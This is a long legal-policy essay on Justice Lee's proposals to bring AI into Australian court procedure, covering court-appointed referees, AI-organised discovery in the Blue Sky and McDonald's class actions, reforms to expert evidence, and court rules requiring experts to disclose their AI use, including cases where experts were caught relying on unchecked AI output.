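Lee's remaining proposal concerned discovery, the stage at which parties hand over relevant documents. An AI system would read the documents in light of the disputed issues, build a chronology, and point out gaps and contradictions. The court would begin with one common account instead of two competing ones, which would also help settle the facts, the first step of his model for experts. Parties could still present any admissible evidence, but they would have to explain any departure from the chronology. That requirement would give the AI's selection of documents real influence over the case, even though Lee described the chronology only as a starting point.

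### How a referee works

Lee answers the worry that courts would be giving their job away by saying that they already get this kind of help from referees. Section 54A of the Federal Court of Australia Act 1976 lets the court send a question to a referee for inquiry and report.

In *VoR Environmental Australia Pty Limited v Taset Inc. (No 2)* (Lee, 2019), VoR claimed less than $1 million over water-treatment equipment that Taset had supplied for a remote mine in Western Australia. At an early hearing, VoR's barrister suggested a referee because somebody with expertise would probably have to travel to the site. The parties agreed on Dr David Tawfik, a chartered engineer who investigates mechanical failures. In April 2018 Lee asked him to report on whether the equipment was fit for its purpose and, if not, who or what was responsible and whether VoR had spent a reasonable amount on fixing it.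 Lee later gave Tawfik a list of 20 questions to address Taset's concerns.

Tawfik could speak to anyone he thought might help without going through solicitors, but he worked mainly from documents and did not visit the site. He sent the parties a draft, and the court allowed each ten pages of comment. Taset sent 67 pages, including new evidence. Tawfik considered the comments and delivered his report in December 2018.

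A referee's report is not binding on its own because, as the Australian Law Reform Commission explains, a referee receives no judicial power. Once the parties have the report, either can ask the court to adopt, vary or reject all or part of it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Referee and Assessor Practice Note (GPN-REF)* adds that the right to be heard does not include a right to be heard twice, so a party that did badly before the referee is not supposed to repeat the same argument before the judge.

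Taset asked Lee to reject the whole report anyway, partly on the ground that Tawfik had ignored some of its arguments. Lee found little merit in this, but he ordered a supplementary report, "more out of hope than expectation" that it would narrow the dispute. Tawfik had to respond to five of Taset's contentions and say which of his conclusions would change if Taset had supervised only part of the installation. This second task resembles the first step of the model in the oration, because Lee specified a version of the facts and asked what followed from it. Lee adopted both reports in full on 17 June 2019, fourteen months after he had first referred the questions.

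The parties normally pay the referee. According to the ALRC, the court can give directions about the fee and make a party provide security for it. In the Taset case, Lee ordered Taset to reimburse VoR $17,855.75 for VoR's share of the supplementary report. If the companies had split the bill equally, that report alone cost about $35,700. The parties pay one referee instead of two experts, but they still pay their lawyers to comment on the draft and argue about whether the court should adopt the report.

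In big cases, a reference can resemble a trial. Sprintlaw's *INPEX Operations Australia Pty Ltd v AkzoNobel NV (No 6)* describes a dispute about an anti-corrosive coating that failed on pipes and equipment at a gas plant in Darwin. In March 2024, with the parties' consent, the court referred nine questions about the amount of damages to a referee and kept the question of liability for itself. The referee held a hearing between 4 November and 18 December 2024 and produced a 224-page report in February 2025.

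INPEX, which was claiming the damages, thought the referee might have used the wrong discount rate. A discount rate converts a future sum of money into its value today. A nominal rate includes inflation, while a real rate excludes it. The referee had written that a secure investment, such as a ten-year government bond, typically determines the real rate. INPEX objected that the bond rate is nominal, so the referee might have allowed for inflation twice.

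Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the bond rate is 4.5%, inflation is 2.5% and a repair will cost $10 million in ten years:

discounted once for inflation: $10 million ÷ 1.045¹⁰ ≈ $6.4 million

discounted twice for inflation: $10 million ÷ (1.045 × 1.025)¹⁰ ≈ $5.0 million

AkzoNobel's side denied any error, and Justice Banks-Smith did not decide who was right. In June 2025 the judge held that a court can send a question back to a referee without first finding a clear error. An ambiguity is enough if it matters to the reasoning and if clearing it up is likely to help resolve the issue justly and efficiently. The referee had to explain himself in a further report, and each party was liable in the first instance for the whole of his fee. According to Sprintlaw, the judge thought it would partly defeat the purpose of the reference to spend a lot of time learning what the referee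 knew just to find out whether he had made a mistake. This is practical, but it makes the referee the first person to assess his own possible error.

Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects AkzoNobel bid to reopen expert evidence in LNG case* reports that in May 2026 the same judge refused to let AkzoNobel reopen its case and tender extracts from expert reports from separate insurance litigation. By then, more than two years had passed since the court sent the damages questions to the referee.

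Judges sometimes change or refuse a report. QLS Proctor (2021) reports that Lee rejected one completely in a workplace case about compensation, essentially because the referee had gone beyond the question. Another judge, Stewart (2020), adopted a report with variations in *Nowra Radiology Pty Ltd v Macintosh*. Some disputes are also poorly suited to a reference. Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *CPB Contractors Pty Limited v Celsus Pty Limited* (2018) records that the court refused to refer the whole of a case involving legally complex allegations of serious wrongdoing against the Crown. References seem to work best with narrow technical questions.

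Referees are still fairly unusual. The NSW Bar Association, in its notice for a seminar at which Lee gave a commentary, *Scientific Expert Evidence* (2025), called it surprising that courts do not commonly use them, though it saw judges becoming more inclined to appoint them.

The comparison with a referee supports Lee on the judge's power, since a judge could reject an AI synthesis as freely as an engineer's report. The comparison is less helpful when something in the report is unclear. Both Lee and Banks-Smith dealt with objections by asking the referee to explain his reasoning. An AI system would answer at once, but it might give a new justification instead of an account of how it reached its original conclusion.

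### The Blue Sky order

Five days after the oration, Lee raised referees and AI in the Blue Sky class action, where he had complained the year before about the huge sums spent on expert opinions. Shareholders are suing a failed investment company, two individuals, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) and several insurers. The hearing, on 27 August 2026, was about security for costs, which is money that the people suing put up in case they lose and have to pay the other side's legal costs.

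The case began in 2022, and the applicants had filed about 1,400 pages setting out what they intended to prove. Lee listed what four of the respondents appeared to have spent on legal costs so far: $1.2 million by Blue Sky, $2.5 million and $1.6 million by the two individuals, and $2.9 million by EY. These amounts total $8.2 million, and none of the four had yet filed any evidence, expert or otherwise.

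This figure shows how expensive a large class action is in general. It doesn't measure what experts cost, because Lee did not break it down. He thought EY might already have engaged "consultants and the like", so the figure may include some specialist work, but he said he lacked the information to judge whether any of the spending was unnecessary. If anything, the figure suggests that even replacing expert reports completely would leave a very large bill.

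By the end of the year, the parties were to go through a structured process to identify the facts they could agree on or at least not dispute. Lee then wanted to identify the "granular questions" that needed specialised opinion and consider sending some or all of them to a referee. This could save more than usual in Blue Sky because the cases against several respondents raise common questions, and one referee could examine each of these once. The traditional process might produce a report from each respondent's expert and replies to all of them. Lee stressed that he had not made up his mind. One referee had already reported on costs in the case and, according to Maurice Blackburn, the court had appointed another for discovery.

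He also ordered the parties to confer by 6 November 2026, with the help of technology experts of their choice, on whether AI was suitable for preparing the case. They had to consider using it to collect and synthesise information about the disputed facts, find areas of agreement, prepare chronologies and summaries, and manage the documents. They then had to give the court a report, a draft protocol or both.

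Lee ordered security only up to the end of the conferral. He said that when he set the rest, he would not assume that every later stage would be run in the most expensive conventional way. This gives the applicants a reason to help design a cheaper trial, because they would probably have to put up less money for it.

### The McDonald's order, and two different jobs for AI

Lee had made a matching order two days earlier in *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)* (Lee, 2026). In that class action, managers at McDonald's restaurants allege that their employers did not pay them for work before and after their rostered shifts. Lee has set aside ten weeks in early 2028 for an initial trial, which is meant to decide the claims of seven employees against seven employers. A mediation is to start with a preliminary conference after 14 May 2027.

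To negotiate sensibly, the applicants need to know how many people they represent, what shifts the records show and how much the employers paid. This information is scattered among different business records in different forms. Lawyers told Lee that assembling such records in earlier cases had involved "vast" expenditure, and he did not want to repeat that without asking whether there was now a better way. So the parties had to consider using AI to analyse this data, as well as for chronologies, summaries and document management. The deadline was again 6 November.

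The managers say they did work that the records missed, so even a perfect AI summary of every roster and clock-in time would not settle whether they did it. Lee recognised this, and wanted to establish what the records show before considering any work they may have missed.

He asked for much the same safeguards in both cases. People must be able to trace the system's output to the original records, the parties must be able to test and correct it, privileged and confidential material must be protected, and humans must supervise the process. In the McDonald's judgment he added that the parties would test and correct the output "to some level", presumably because nobody can recheck every shift.

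The Queensland Law Society's magazine called the McDonald's order "creative" in QLS Proctor's *Judge orders parties to probe use of AI to prepare evidence*. Clifford Chance's *Australia’s Federal Court puts AI to the test* describes the two orders as a move from regulating how lawyers use AI to testing whether it can help run a complex case, and suggests that other countries' courts may follow. (The law firm acts for EY in Blue Sky.)

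Both orders are about organising documents. Neither provides for an AI system to supply the specialist knowledge that a court would otherwise get from an economist or an engineer, which is the use described in the oration that threatens expert witnesses. In Blue Sky, Lee's approach was to use AI for the documents and possibly a human referee for the specialised questions.

A chronology of documents is easier to check than a synthesis of research. If a chronology dates an email to 3 March, a lawyer can open the email. The set of documents is also fixed, so it is at least possible to find out whether the system missed one. To check a claim in a synthesis that economists prefer sector indexes, the lawyer can open the cited articles, but has to know the field to judge whether they are representative, whether other economists have answered them and whether they apply to this company. Success with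 documents would therefore be only weak evidence that AI can synthesise research.

Checking AI's work takes time even for the easier job. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use to summarise over*, reports that a judge called off a hearing to allow time to check the accuracy of AI summaries of more than 7,500 documents. Any estimate of AI's savings has to subtract the cost of such checks.

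A month after the November deadline, there appears to be no public record of what the parties in either case filed, or of any protocol Lee has approved. The next hearing in the McDonald's case cannot take place before 7 December 2026.

### The share-price dispute under Lee's model

Nobody has yet tried the whole model on a case, but the invented share-price dispute suggests what would happen. The shareholders' economist used a whole-market index and attributed a fall of 5 percentage points to the company's accounting news, which came to $10 million on 20 million shares bought at $10. The company's economist used a sector index and got half that, and the company argued for zero because the result was not statistically significant.

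Suppose the shareholders had alleged five pieces of undisclosed information. The judge decides the breach first, without needing an economist, and finds that the company should have disclosed only the accounting problem, and only from 1 March. The economists then have to model one combination instead of as many as 31. If investors bought 12 million of the 20 million shares after 1 March, the finding also reduces the two estimates to $6 million and $3 million.

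Part of the argument about benchmarks may also be factual. The shareholders' economist rejected the sector index because the company's own news might have pushed down its rivals' share prices. If the announcement came at noon and the sector had already lost most of its 5% by then, that explanation largely fails. If the sector fell in the hour after the announcement, the explanation remains possible, though other bad news could have come out in the same hour.

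The AI system then assembles the research on benchmarks. The judge would learn from a good synthesis that a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the loss was zero, which defeats the company's boldest argument. The judge could also learn that economists use both kinds of index, and when each tends to work better. That would be more useful than a single figure from a referee who did not mention that a colleague might have reached another. But if the timing evidence is unclear, the judge still has a range of $3 million to $6 million. The parties could call their economists on that one question, and their reports should be much shorter.

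The AI system helps less if the company cut its profit forecast in the same announcement. The judge can find as a fact that the two pieces of news came out together, and the AI system can describe how economists try to separate their effects, for example by looking at how far analysts changed their forecasts. Someone still has to apply those methods to this company. One economist might assign 4 of the 5 percentage points to the accounting problem and another only 1. On 12 million shares, those estimates come to $4.8 million and $1.2 million.

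It is also unclear what would have happened if the company had made an honest announcement on 1 March. The company would have known less then than when it finally confessed, so the announcement would have been vaguer. A court can decide roughly what the company should have said, but nobody observed how investors would have reacted to it. Commonwealth Bank shareholders lost on this kind of question in the Full Court.

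*Boral* has in effect already been through the first step. The parties still dispute how much of the fall the breach caused, and Lee's model helps least with that question.

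## The case for keeping human experts and improving the procedure

Someone can accept nearly everything Lee says about cost and partisanship and still want to keep human experts. On this view, the faults come from how lawyers and courts use experts, and better procedure can fix them. No bar association or body of expert witnesses appears to have published a direct reply to Lee's keynote. People who hold this view have mostly argued for it in other speeches or acted on it in court.

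Lady Simler, a justice of the United Kingdom Supreme Court, gave one such speech in London in October 2025, a year before Lee's. According to a summary by the Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, most of her advice was practical. In their reports, experts should record each decision about method and the reason for it, acknowledge what is uncertain, and say when no definite conclusion is possible. They should also use the other side's report to test their own assumptions, and admit openly if they change their minds.

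Some of Simler's advice would help with Lee's complaints. If an economist explained in her first report why she chose a sector index, and what the whole-market index would have shown, the other side would have much less to uncover in cross-examination. But the advice relies on experts to correct themselves, and the forensic psychologists in Murrie's experiment did not notice that they were leaning towards whoever had hired them. It also does not address whether an ordinary litigant can afford an expert.

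### What each reform is supposed to fix

A conference between experts, followed by a joint report, deals with disagreements that are only apparent, such as the one between the two engineers whose instructions differed on when the walls cracked. The engineers may agree that the pit would have cracked sound walls and that cracks from the year before must have another cause. The judge then learns from their joint report that they agree on the engineering and that the case depends on when the walls cracked.

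The Federal Court of Australia is still working on its procedure for patent cases. At its seminars on joint reports in March and April 2026, it asked for comments on the standard directions it had introduced a year earlier.

Concurrent evidence, known as the hot tub, addresses a weakness of ordinary cross-examination, in which a barrister who is not an engineer questions an engineer. It lets the other engineer challenge a doubtful answer immediately. An expert is probably less likely to exaggerate while sitting next to someone who would notice.

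Both sides instruct a single joint expert and share the fee, so there are no opposing reports. The expert is still a witness, unlike a referee, who conducts an inquiry for the court. Courts in England and New South Wales can order parties to use a joint expert. This looks like the most useful reform for the people Lee worried about in the keynote, because the owners of the building would pay for half of one report instead of all of their own.

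The drawback, as with any single neutral expert, is that the court gets only one opinion. A party that dislikes the joint expert's answer may also hire its own engineer to look for mistakes. If both sides do that, the case has three experts instead of two.

Two further reforms limit how much expert evidence the parties produce. A court can restrict each side to one expert per issue, and it can insist on approving the questions before the experts start writing. Approving the questions comes earliest in the process, so it most directly addresses Lee's complaint that problems emerge only after the parties have paid for the reports.

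### How concurrent evidence became normal

In *Innovation*, a speech to intellectual property lawyers, Jackman (2025) traces concurrent evidence to experiments by Justice Andrew Rogers, whom he calls probably the most innovative judge Australia has had. Rogers had the experts confer, then put them in the witness box together and encouraged them to question each other. He defended the method in a 1985 insurance case, *Spika Trading v Royal Insurance*.

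Rogers needed to defend the procedure because the High Court had unanimously condemned it in 1980, after the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal adopted it. The High Court thought it would hamper cross-examination and make it difficult to assess any one witness, and that its main purpose was to stop lawyers exploring whether witnesses were believable. Rogers replied that it brought out the points in dispute clearly and quickly. Jackman, a Federal Court judge, says the method is now "almost invariably adopted" and that time has proved Rogers right. Courts accepted it only after barristers whose approach Rogers had shaped became judges.

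Such wide use is good evidence that judges find the method helpful. They know whether they understood the experts better, but they rarely find out whether they reached the right answer. The formal evaluations have a similar weakness. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions, studied the method in its Sydney registry and published the results in 2005. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, published a study in 2016. Both relied heavily on participants' accounts of their experience, which were broadly favourable. Neither assigned cases at random to the old and new methods, so they are weak evidence of how much money the new method saves or whether it makes decisions more accurate.

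The High Court's worry is still partly reasonable. A fluent expert may do better in a discussion than a careful one, and a barrister who has to share the questioning has less chance to take one witness through a long chain of reasoning.

Lee could also use this history to defend his own proposals for AI. The hot tub was once a trial judge's experiment with the weight of authority against it, and Jackman concluded from its history that one trial judge's leadership can overcome misplaced opposition, even from the country's highest court.

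### Credit Suisse and the second expert

Greensill, a finance group whose programs turned companies' unpaid invoices into investments, collapsed in March 2021. Two Credit Suisse funds that bought notes through those programs are suing an insurer and several other parties in the Federal Court. In December 2024 the Court ordered that all questions for the experts needed its prior approval, and that parties with the same interest in an issue could call only one expert on it.

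Thawley (2026), in *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited (Expert Report)*, explains why the Court wanted such tight control. The pleadings in the Greensill cases exceed 23,000 pages. The cases involve over a dozen streams of expert evidence, and the Court will have to make findings about the laws of Switzerland, Luxembourg, Japan, Germany, and England and Wales. Thawley added that, even without an order, the Court expects a party to use one expert in each discipline unless that party gives early notice that it wants more.

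The respondents say Credit Suisse companies were partly to blame for the funds' losses. In March 2025 the Court therefore approved questions about what a reasonably competent investor or manager in those companies' position would have done. The questions covered checks before buying the notes, monitoring of the investment, the relationship with Greensill, and recovery of the debts. The respondents jointly hired one expert, Adam Fairhead, instead of one each.

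Credit Suisse formally hired Matthias Pelzer in December 2025. One of the companies at issue was a Swiss portfolio manager, and Pelzer had already warned that he was not qualified to give an opinion on Swiss standards. There was no evidence that Credit Suisse looked for a second expert then. It began looking in March 2026, after receiving Fairhead's report, and found Richard Bateson in April. It served Pelzer's report on 13 May and Bateson's 17 days later.

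The respondents objected that Fairhead would have to deal with two experts in the conference, in the joint report and at trial. Credit Suisse also changed its explanation. It had first told the respondents that it needed someone to cover the position of a manager regulated under Swiss law. At the hearing, it said that Bateson was an expert in managing structured credit products, a type of complex investment, wherever the manager was. It said he was not an expert in Swiss regulation.

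Thawley said that Credit Suisse should have raised the issue earlier and that its first explanation was "at best unclear". He still admitted Bateson's report because it addressed a part of Fairhead's report that Pelzer had not, the respondents had time to answer it, and excluding it would have harmed Credit Suisse more than admitting it harmed the respondents.

The ruling was sensible, but it shows why courts relax such limits. As with Jackson's evidence in *Boral*, the parties had already spent the money, and excluding the report might also have left the judge without an answer on one point. A party that pays for a second expert before asking permission may therefore be in a stronger position than one that asks first.

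Approving the questions did not settle how the experts should answer them either. Fairhead judged the Swiss manager partly against European rules on how firms design and approve financial products. Pelzer approached the issue from the law of Luxembourg, where the funds were based, and Bateson used a typical structured credit product as his benchmark. If Fairhead and Pelzer had met in December 2025, before either had finished a report, they would probably have found the gap in Pelzer's expertise and the disagreement about benchmarks.

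### What the experts contributed in Brambles

*Southernwood v Brambles* is the best recent example of human experts helping a court reach an answer. In August 2016, Brambles, an Australian pallet company, forecast that its underlying profit would grow 9 to 11% in the year to June 2017. It repeated the forecast on 16 November, although its main American pallet business had missed its sales budget every month since July. On 23 January 2017 it withdrew the forecast, and its shares fell about 15.8%.

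On 10 April 2026, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court found that Brambles had misled investors and breached its disclosure duty from 16 November until the withdrawal, and that this had caused them loss. According to Ashurst's *And then one did*, it was the first time an Australian court had found both liability and loss in a securities class action.

The economists were Voetmann for the shareholders and Unni for Brambles, the same pair as in *Boral*. Their event studies used different methods, but both calculated an abnormal return of $1.85 a share for the January announcement. Ashurst quotes a description of this agreement as "rare and wondrous".

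Murphy still had to decide whether the January announcement was a fair substitute for what Brambles should have told the market earlier, and he found the two "substantially economically equivalent". The Commonwealth Bank's shareholders had failed in the Full Court because their case lacked this equivalence. It was easier to find in *Brambles* because the company should have said in November that it would probably miss its forecast, and in January it withdrew that forecast.

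He also had to deal with the weeks before 21 December, when the profit forecast no longer had reasonable grounds but the shareholders had not shown the same of the sales forecast. He attributed 85% of the abnormal return to the profit forecast:

0.85 × $1.85 ≈ $1.57 a share

People who bought from 21 December until the withdrawal lost the full $1.85 per share. In *Southernwood v Brambles Limited (No 4)* (Murphy, 2026), the judge awarded the trustees of a superannuation fund $2,255.15 plus interest, which matches a loss of $1.85 on each of 1,219 shares. The other lead applicant got nothing because she had not bought her shares in the right period.

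The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) writes that earlier shareholder cases failed because the expert evidence was too imprecise about how much of the loss the breach had caused. So it mattered a great deal that the company's own economist arrived at the shareholders' figure. A judge with only one event study, or with an AI synthesis of research on event studies, would not have had that check. The agreement is a counterexample to Lee's observation that the two sides' event studies almost always conflict. *Boral* is another, but the same two economists appeared in both cases, so the cases are weak evidence about event studies in general.

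Other parts of the case support Justice Lee. Brambles told Murphy that the shareholders had relied heavily until closing submissions on another expert, David Lee (not the judge), whose evidence the Court had given no weight. The shareholders proved the breach anyway. According to Ashurst, they called no ordinary witnesses on liability and built their case from the company's management accounts and emails. The shareholders accepted that they should not recover the cost of David Lee's evidence, and Brambles did not ask for the cost of answering it, so each side bore its own costs for evidence that apparently did not affect the outcome.

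In June 2026 Murphy thought the shareholders' recoverable costs were probably around $20 million. By August, in *Southernwood v Brambles Limited (No 5)* (Murphy, 2026), he estimated $10–12 million. Brambles expected to spend between $170,000 and $220,000 just on assessing those costs. None of these figures shows how much of the costs went to experts.

The result may also change on appeal. Brambles (2026) announced on 1 July that it had filed one. Murphy, whose trial judgment is 1,257 pages long, expected the appeal to take at least seven hearing days and said it would not be surprising if the decision came only in late 2027. *Zonia* left questions of causation and loss open, so the Full Court may have to decide whether Murphy's approach to them was right. Brambles may also rely on what the High Court said about incomplete information.

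### Do the reforms come too late?

Lee objects that most of these reforms take effect after the parties have paid for the reports. The Federal Court of Australia's *Masters v Lombe (Liquidator)* (2019), an unsuccessful shareholder case about the failed investment group Babcock & Brown, fits his description. Each side's expert wrote at least two reports, and the experts also produced a joint report and gave concurrent evidence.

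Lee made a broader version of the argument in the August oration. Litigation became extravagant, he said, because "each procedural innovation, viewed in isolation, has appeared sensible", while the cumulative effect was increasingly unmanageable. Conferences and joint reports fit this pattern when they add to the old steps without replacing any.

Some invented fees for the two engineers illustrate how the timing of their conference affects the total cost. In the usual order, the engineers write full reports and replies before they confer. If they confer first, the conference costs more because they must inspect the building and read the documents beforehand, but they may then need to write only a short report on what they still dispute.

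| Cost per engineer | Usual order | Early conference narrows the dispute | Early conference fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference and joint report | $6,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Individual report | $20,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Reply | $10,000 | none | $10,000 |
| Evidence at trial | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total for both engineers** | **$80,000** | **$48,000** | **$92,000** |

Concurrent evidence can do little to reduce the $80,000. Even if it halved the cost of the engineers' time at trial, it would save only $4,000. An early conference saves $32,000 when it works and wastes $12,000 when it doesn't, so on these figures it is worth trying if the chance of narrowing the dispute is above about 27%. The real savings could be larger because, as Lee pointed out, an expert report involves costs well beyond the expert's fee. Fewer reports would also mean fewer briefings, drafts and meetings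 with barristers.

Early control of the questions can also deal with some disputes about facts. The court could ask both engineers what caused the cracks if the walls were sound before the digging, and what caused them if they were not. The judge could then decide at trial which version was true and use the matching answer. This would achieve much of what Lee wants from deciding the facts first, without a separate hearing or the risk of an appeal halfway through the case.

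This approach works well when there are two versions of the facts, but badly in a shareholder case with 31 possible combinations of undisclosed information, where Lee's plan to decide the breach first makes more sense. It also requires a judge to understand the case early enough to recognise a bad question, which is difficult when the pleadings run to thousands of pages. Even a good question can get a poor answer, and nobody will discover that until the expert has written the answer and billed for it.

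Controlling expert evidence earlier is therefore a partial answer to Lee, and it works better for the cracked building than for *Brambles* or Credit Suisse. Lee's own plan for Blue Sky relies on it, since he wants to settle the specialist questions before anyone writes a report.

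## The case for human experts who use AI under disclosure rules

Most courts with rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content from instructions) have been more cautious than Lee. They keep human experts, let them use AI within limits, and hold them personally responsible for their opinions. The engineer in the cracked-building case could use AI to sort through hundreds of pages of soil tests, but she would still have to sign the report and defend it in the witness box.

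The advantage of a human expert over an AI synthesis is that, if the report is wrong, a barrister can ask her how she arrived at it, and she has a reputation to lose. Letting experts use AI under disclosure rules also requires little new law, since an expert's duty to the court already covers whatever she signs.

But courts will find it harder to police AI in an expert's report than in a lawyer's argument. In a speech at a Canadian seminar on judging, Kyrou (2026), a judge on Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, pointed out that judges can check a lawyer's facts and law themselves. An expert may write about a subject the judge has never studied, using a specialised AI program the judge has never seen, so the judge is less likely to notice a mistake.

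### When an expert has to tell the court

Australia has no national rule. The table compares the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), known as SC Gen 23, and the Supreme Court of Victoria's SC Gen 25 (May 2026). "Leave" means the court's permission.

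| | Federal Court | New South Wales | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an expert may do | Use generative AI, provided the opinion and reasoning are her own | Use AI on the report's content only with leave | Use AI with "particular caution", and check what it produces |
| Leave | Not needed | Needed before AI drafts or prepares any part of the report | Not needed |
| Disclosure | At the start of the report, for the more important uses | In the report, with a record of the prompts attached | When the court asks |
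| Breach | Costs orders, and possible legal or professional trouble | No specific penalty in the note | Costs orders if the document is inaccurate |

In the Federal Court, an expert must disclose if she used AI to summarise or analyse information she relied on for her opinion, or to make images or recordings for the court. She must also disclose any other use of AI that might reasonably affect whether the evidence is admissible or what the court does with it. She should state as concisely as possible where and how she used AI, and be ready to tell the court which tool she used and why.

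An expert in New South Wales who wants leave to use AI must identify the program and its version, the intended use, the benefit she expects and the documents she plans to enter into it. If the court agrees, her report must say which parts relied on AI. She must also attach a record of her use, including prompts and settings, unless the court excuses her because the record would be too long or serve no purpose. The court gives statistical analysis and searches of very large data sets as examples of what experts might do with leave, so an economist could ask to use AI for an event study.

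The New South Wales note exempts spelling and grammar checks, transcription, translation and ordinary search engines. It also exempts research software, but only for legal research. An engineer who gets a written answer from an AI tool for engineering papers therefore has no exemption, though a barrister who searches for cases with a similar tool does.

In Victoria, an expert does not have to volunteer that she used AI, but she must be able to identify the passages it produced and explain how she checked them. She can't check them by asking a second AI tool whether the first was right, but she may check them against original documents stored inside an AI tool.

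If the engineer has AI summarise the soil tests and bases her opinion on the summary, she would have to say so on the first page in the Federal Court. In Victoria, she could wait until she was asked. In New South Wales, she would need leave if the summary went into her report. If she only used the summary to decide which tests to read, she could argue that this was preparatory work, which the court allows for witnesses generally. The part of the note on expert reports doesn't repeat that allowance, so a careful engineer would ask the court first.

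Of these approaches, only asking the court first lets it object before the client has paid for the report. This isn't always possible, however. A patient suing a surgeon in New South Wales has to serve an expert report with the claim, before there is a case in which to seek leave. The patient can then only seek leave to rely on an AI-assisted report at the first hearing, when the expert has already written it and billed for it. This is close to Lee's complaint that problems with expert evidence come to light too late.

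The lack of a specific penalty in New South Wales may not matter much. A judge anywhere can give a suspect report little weight, and *Generative AI*, a guide for solicitors from By Lawyers, records matching changes to the state's court rules, including the code of conduct for experts. In November 2025, *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (Bell, 2025) invited the profession to comment on the note, but the January 2025 version still appears to be in force.

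All three courts also restrict what people may enter into an AI tool. In the Federal Court, entering material can be a problem even if the tool is closed, meaning that it keeps data in a controlled environment. A party that receives documents the other side had to hand over may generally use them only for that case. An economist who works on two class actions could breach that obligation if her tool kept material from the first and used it in the second.

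The Administrative Review Tribunal's rule addresses accuracy more directly. Kyrou explains that an expert must identify any AI content and certify that she has personally checked all of it, including the research cited in support, and is satisfied that it is accurate and reliable. The tribunal then knows that the expert claims to have checked the content, which it wouldn't know if she had only disclosed that she used AI.

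### The English proposal and the November instruction

England and Wales may soon have a rule like the Federal Court's, though it is still only a recommendation. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council, the advisory body that had earlier studied the hot tub, recommended that experts declare when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of a report. The declaration, one of 15 recommendations, would need to include enough information for people to scrutinise the evidence properly, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

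Ordinary witnesses would face a stricter test than experts, having to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the council wants their evidence in their own words. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments. It is reasonable to treat experts differently from ordinary witnesses because a second engineer can repeat the first one's calculations, which is impossible with a neighbour's memory of when the cracks appeared.

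A week after the report came out, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who had helped lead the council's working group, told experts to start disclosing their use of AI immediately. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) calls this an instruction, but it isn't binding, because she said it in a keynote speech at the Bond Solon Expert Witness Conference in London on 6 November 2026 and not in a case. Experts still have good reason to follow it, since she warned that those who don't properly disclose AI's influence could face searching questions in cross-examination.

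Smith wanted experts to work out, as soon as they receive instructions, whether data protection, intellectual property or professional rules prevent them from using AI. She wanted them to then tell the solicitor what they intend to do, even if nobody has asked. She expected the eventual declaration to cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for it. She expected it to name the tool only in exceptional cases, whereas in New South Wales the expert must always name it.

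Telling the solicitor early about the AI takes little effort and can avoid wasting money on a report that a court may later distrust. It doesn't protect the other side, who will learn about the AI only when the report arrives.

The English proposal's weak point is the word "influenced". Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count. If an engineer types a question into a search engine, reads the AI summary and then opens a paper it mentions, AI has arguably influenced her report. If everyone has to declare such searches, judges will soon ignore the declarations. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed exempting transcription, spell checking and similar help, but it is harder to decide whether research should be exempt.

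An expert also can't declare an influence she hasn't noticed, and the psychologists in Murrie's experiment did not notice theirs. An engineer who reads an AI summary before looking at the soil tests may sincerely believe she would have reached the same opinion without it.

### Reports that failed in court

In the best-known failure, *Kohls v Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general defended a state law restricting election deepfakes and relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on misinformation. According to Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, the declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist. The lawyers challenging the law discovered this when they looked for the sources. Hancock admitted using the AI model GPT-4o while drafting and said he had missed the false citations, but he stood by his opinions.

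In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's evidence and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected version. Bond Solon's *Experts would be wise to heed a recent warning to lawyers* (2025) quotes her as writing that Hancock had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". His opinions may well have been right. But a judge who can't assess the science has to rely partly on the expert's care, and Hancock had signed something he hadn't checked.

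Anyone can look up a citation, so finding his mistake did not require a disclosure rule. Calculations can be harder to check. In *Garbage in, garbage out*, Whittaker describes a New York dispute over a trustee's decision to keep a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it. The beneficiary's damages expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to cross-check his figures. When questioned, he could not remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used.

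The judge in that case tried Copilot himself. He asked it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021, and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. A 0.3% difference would hardly matter in most disputes about damages. The more serious problem was that nobody could reconstruct the expert's check. New South Wales requires an attached record, which would have supplied the missing prompts, though running them again might have produced a different answer. A spreadsheet would have been better, since it gives the same result every time and shows the formula.

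The English case *Cornwall Council v M* (2026) concerned how much of an expert's evidence was the expert's own work. According to So, an independent social worker used Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives or friends who might care for a child, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give that evidence considerable weight. Such an assessment is useful largely because it offers the judgment of someone who has met the family, and the judge could not be sure whose judgment this was, even if every sentence was accurate.

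Australian examples mostly involve lawyers and people representing themselves. Kyrou cites several lawyers whom courts referred for disciplinary investigation over unchecked AI material, but no experts. Experts may have been more careful, or fewer of them may have used AI. But his argument suggests that experts' errors may also be going unnoticed, because a judge can find out in minutes that a case was invented but may never spot a made-up technical detail, such as a property of clay.

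### How many experts use AI

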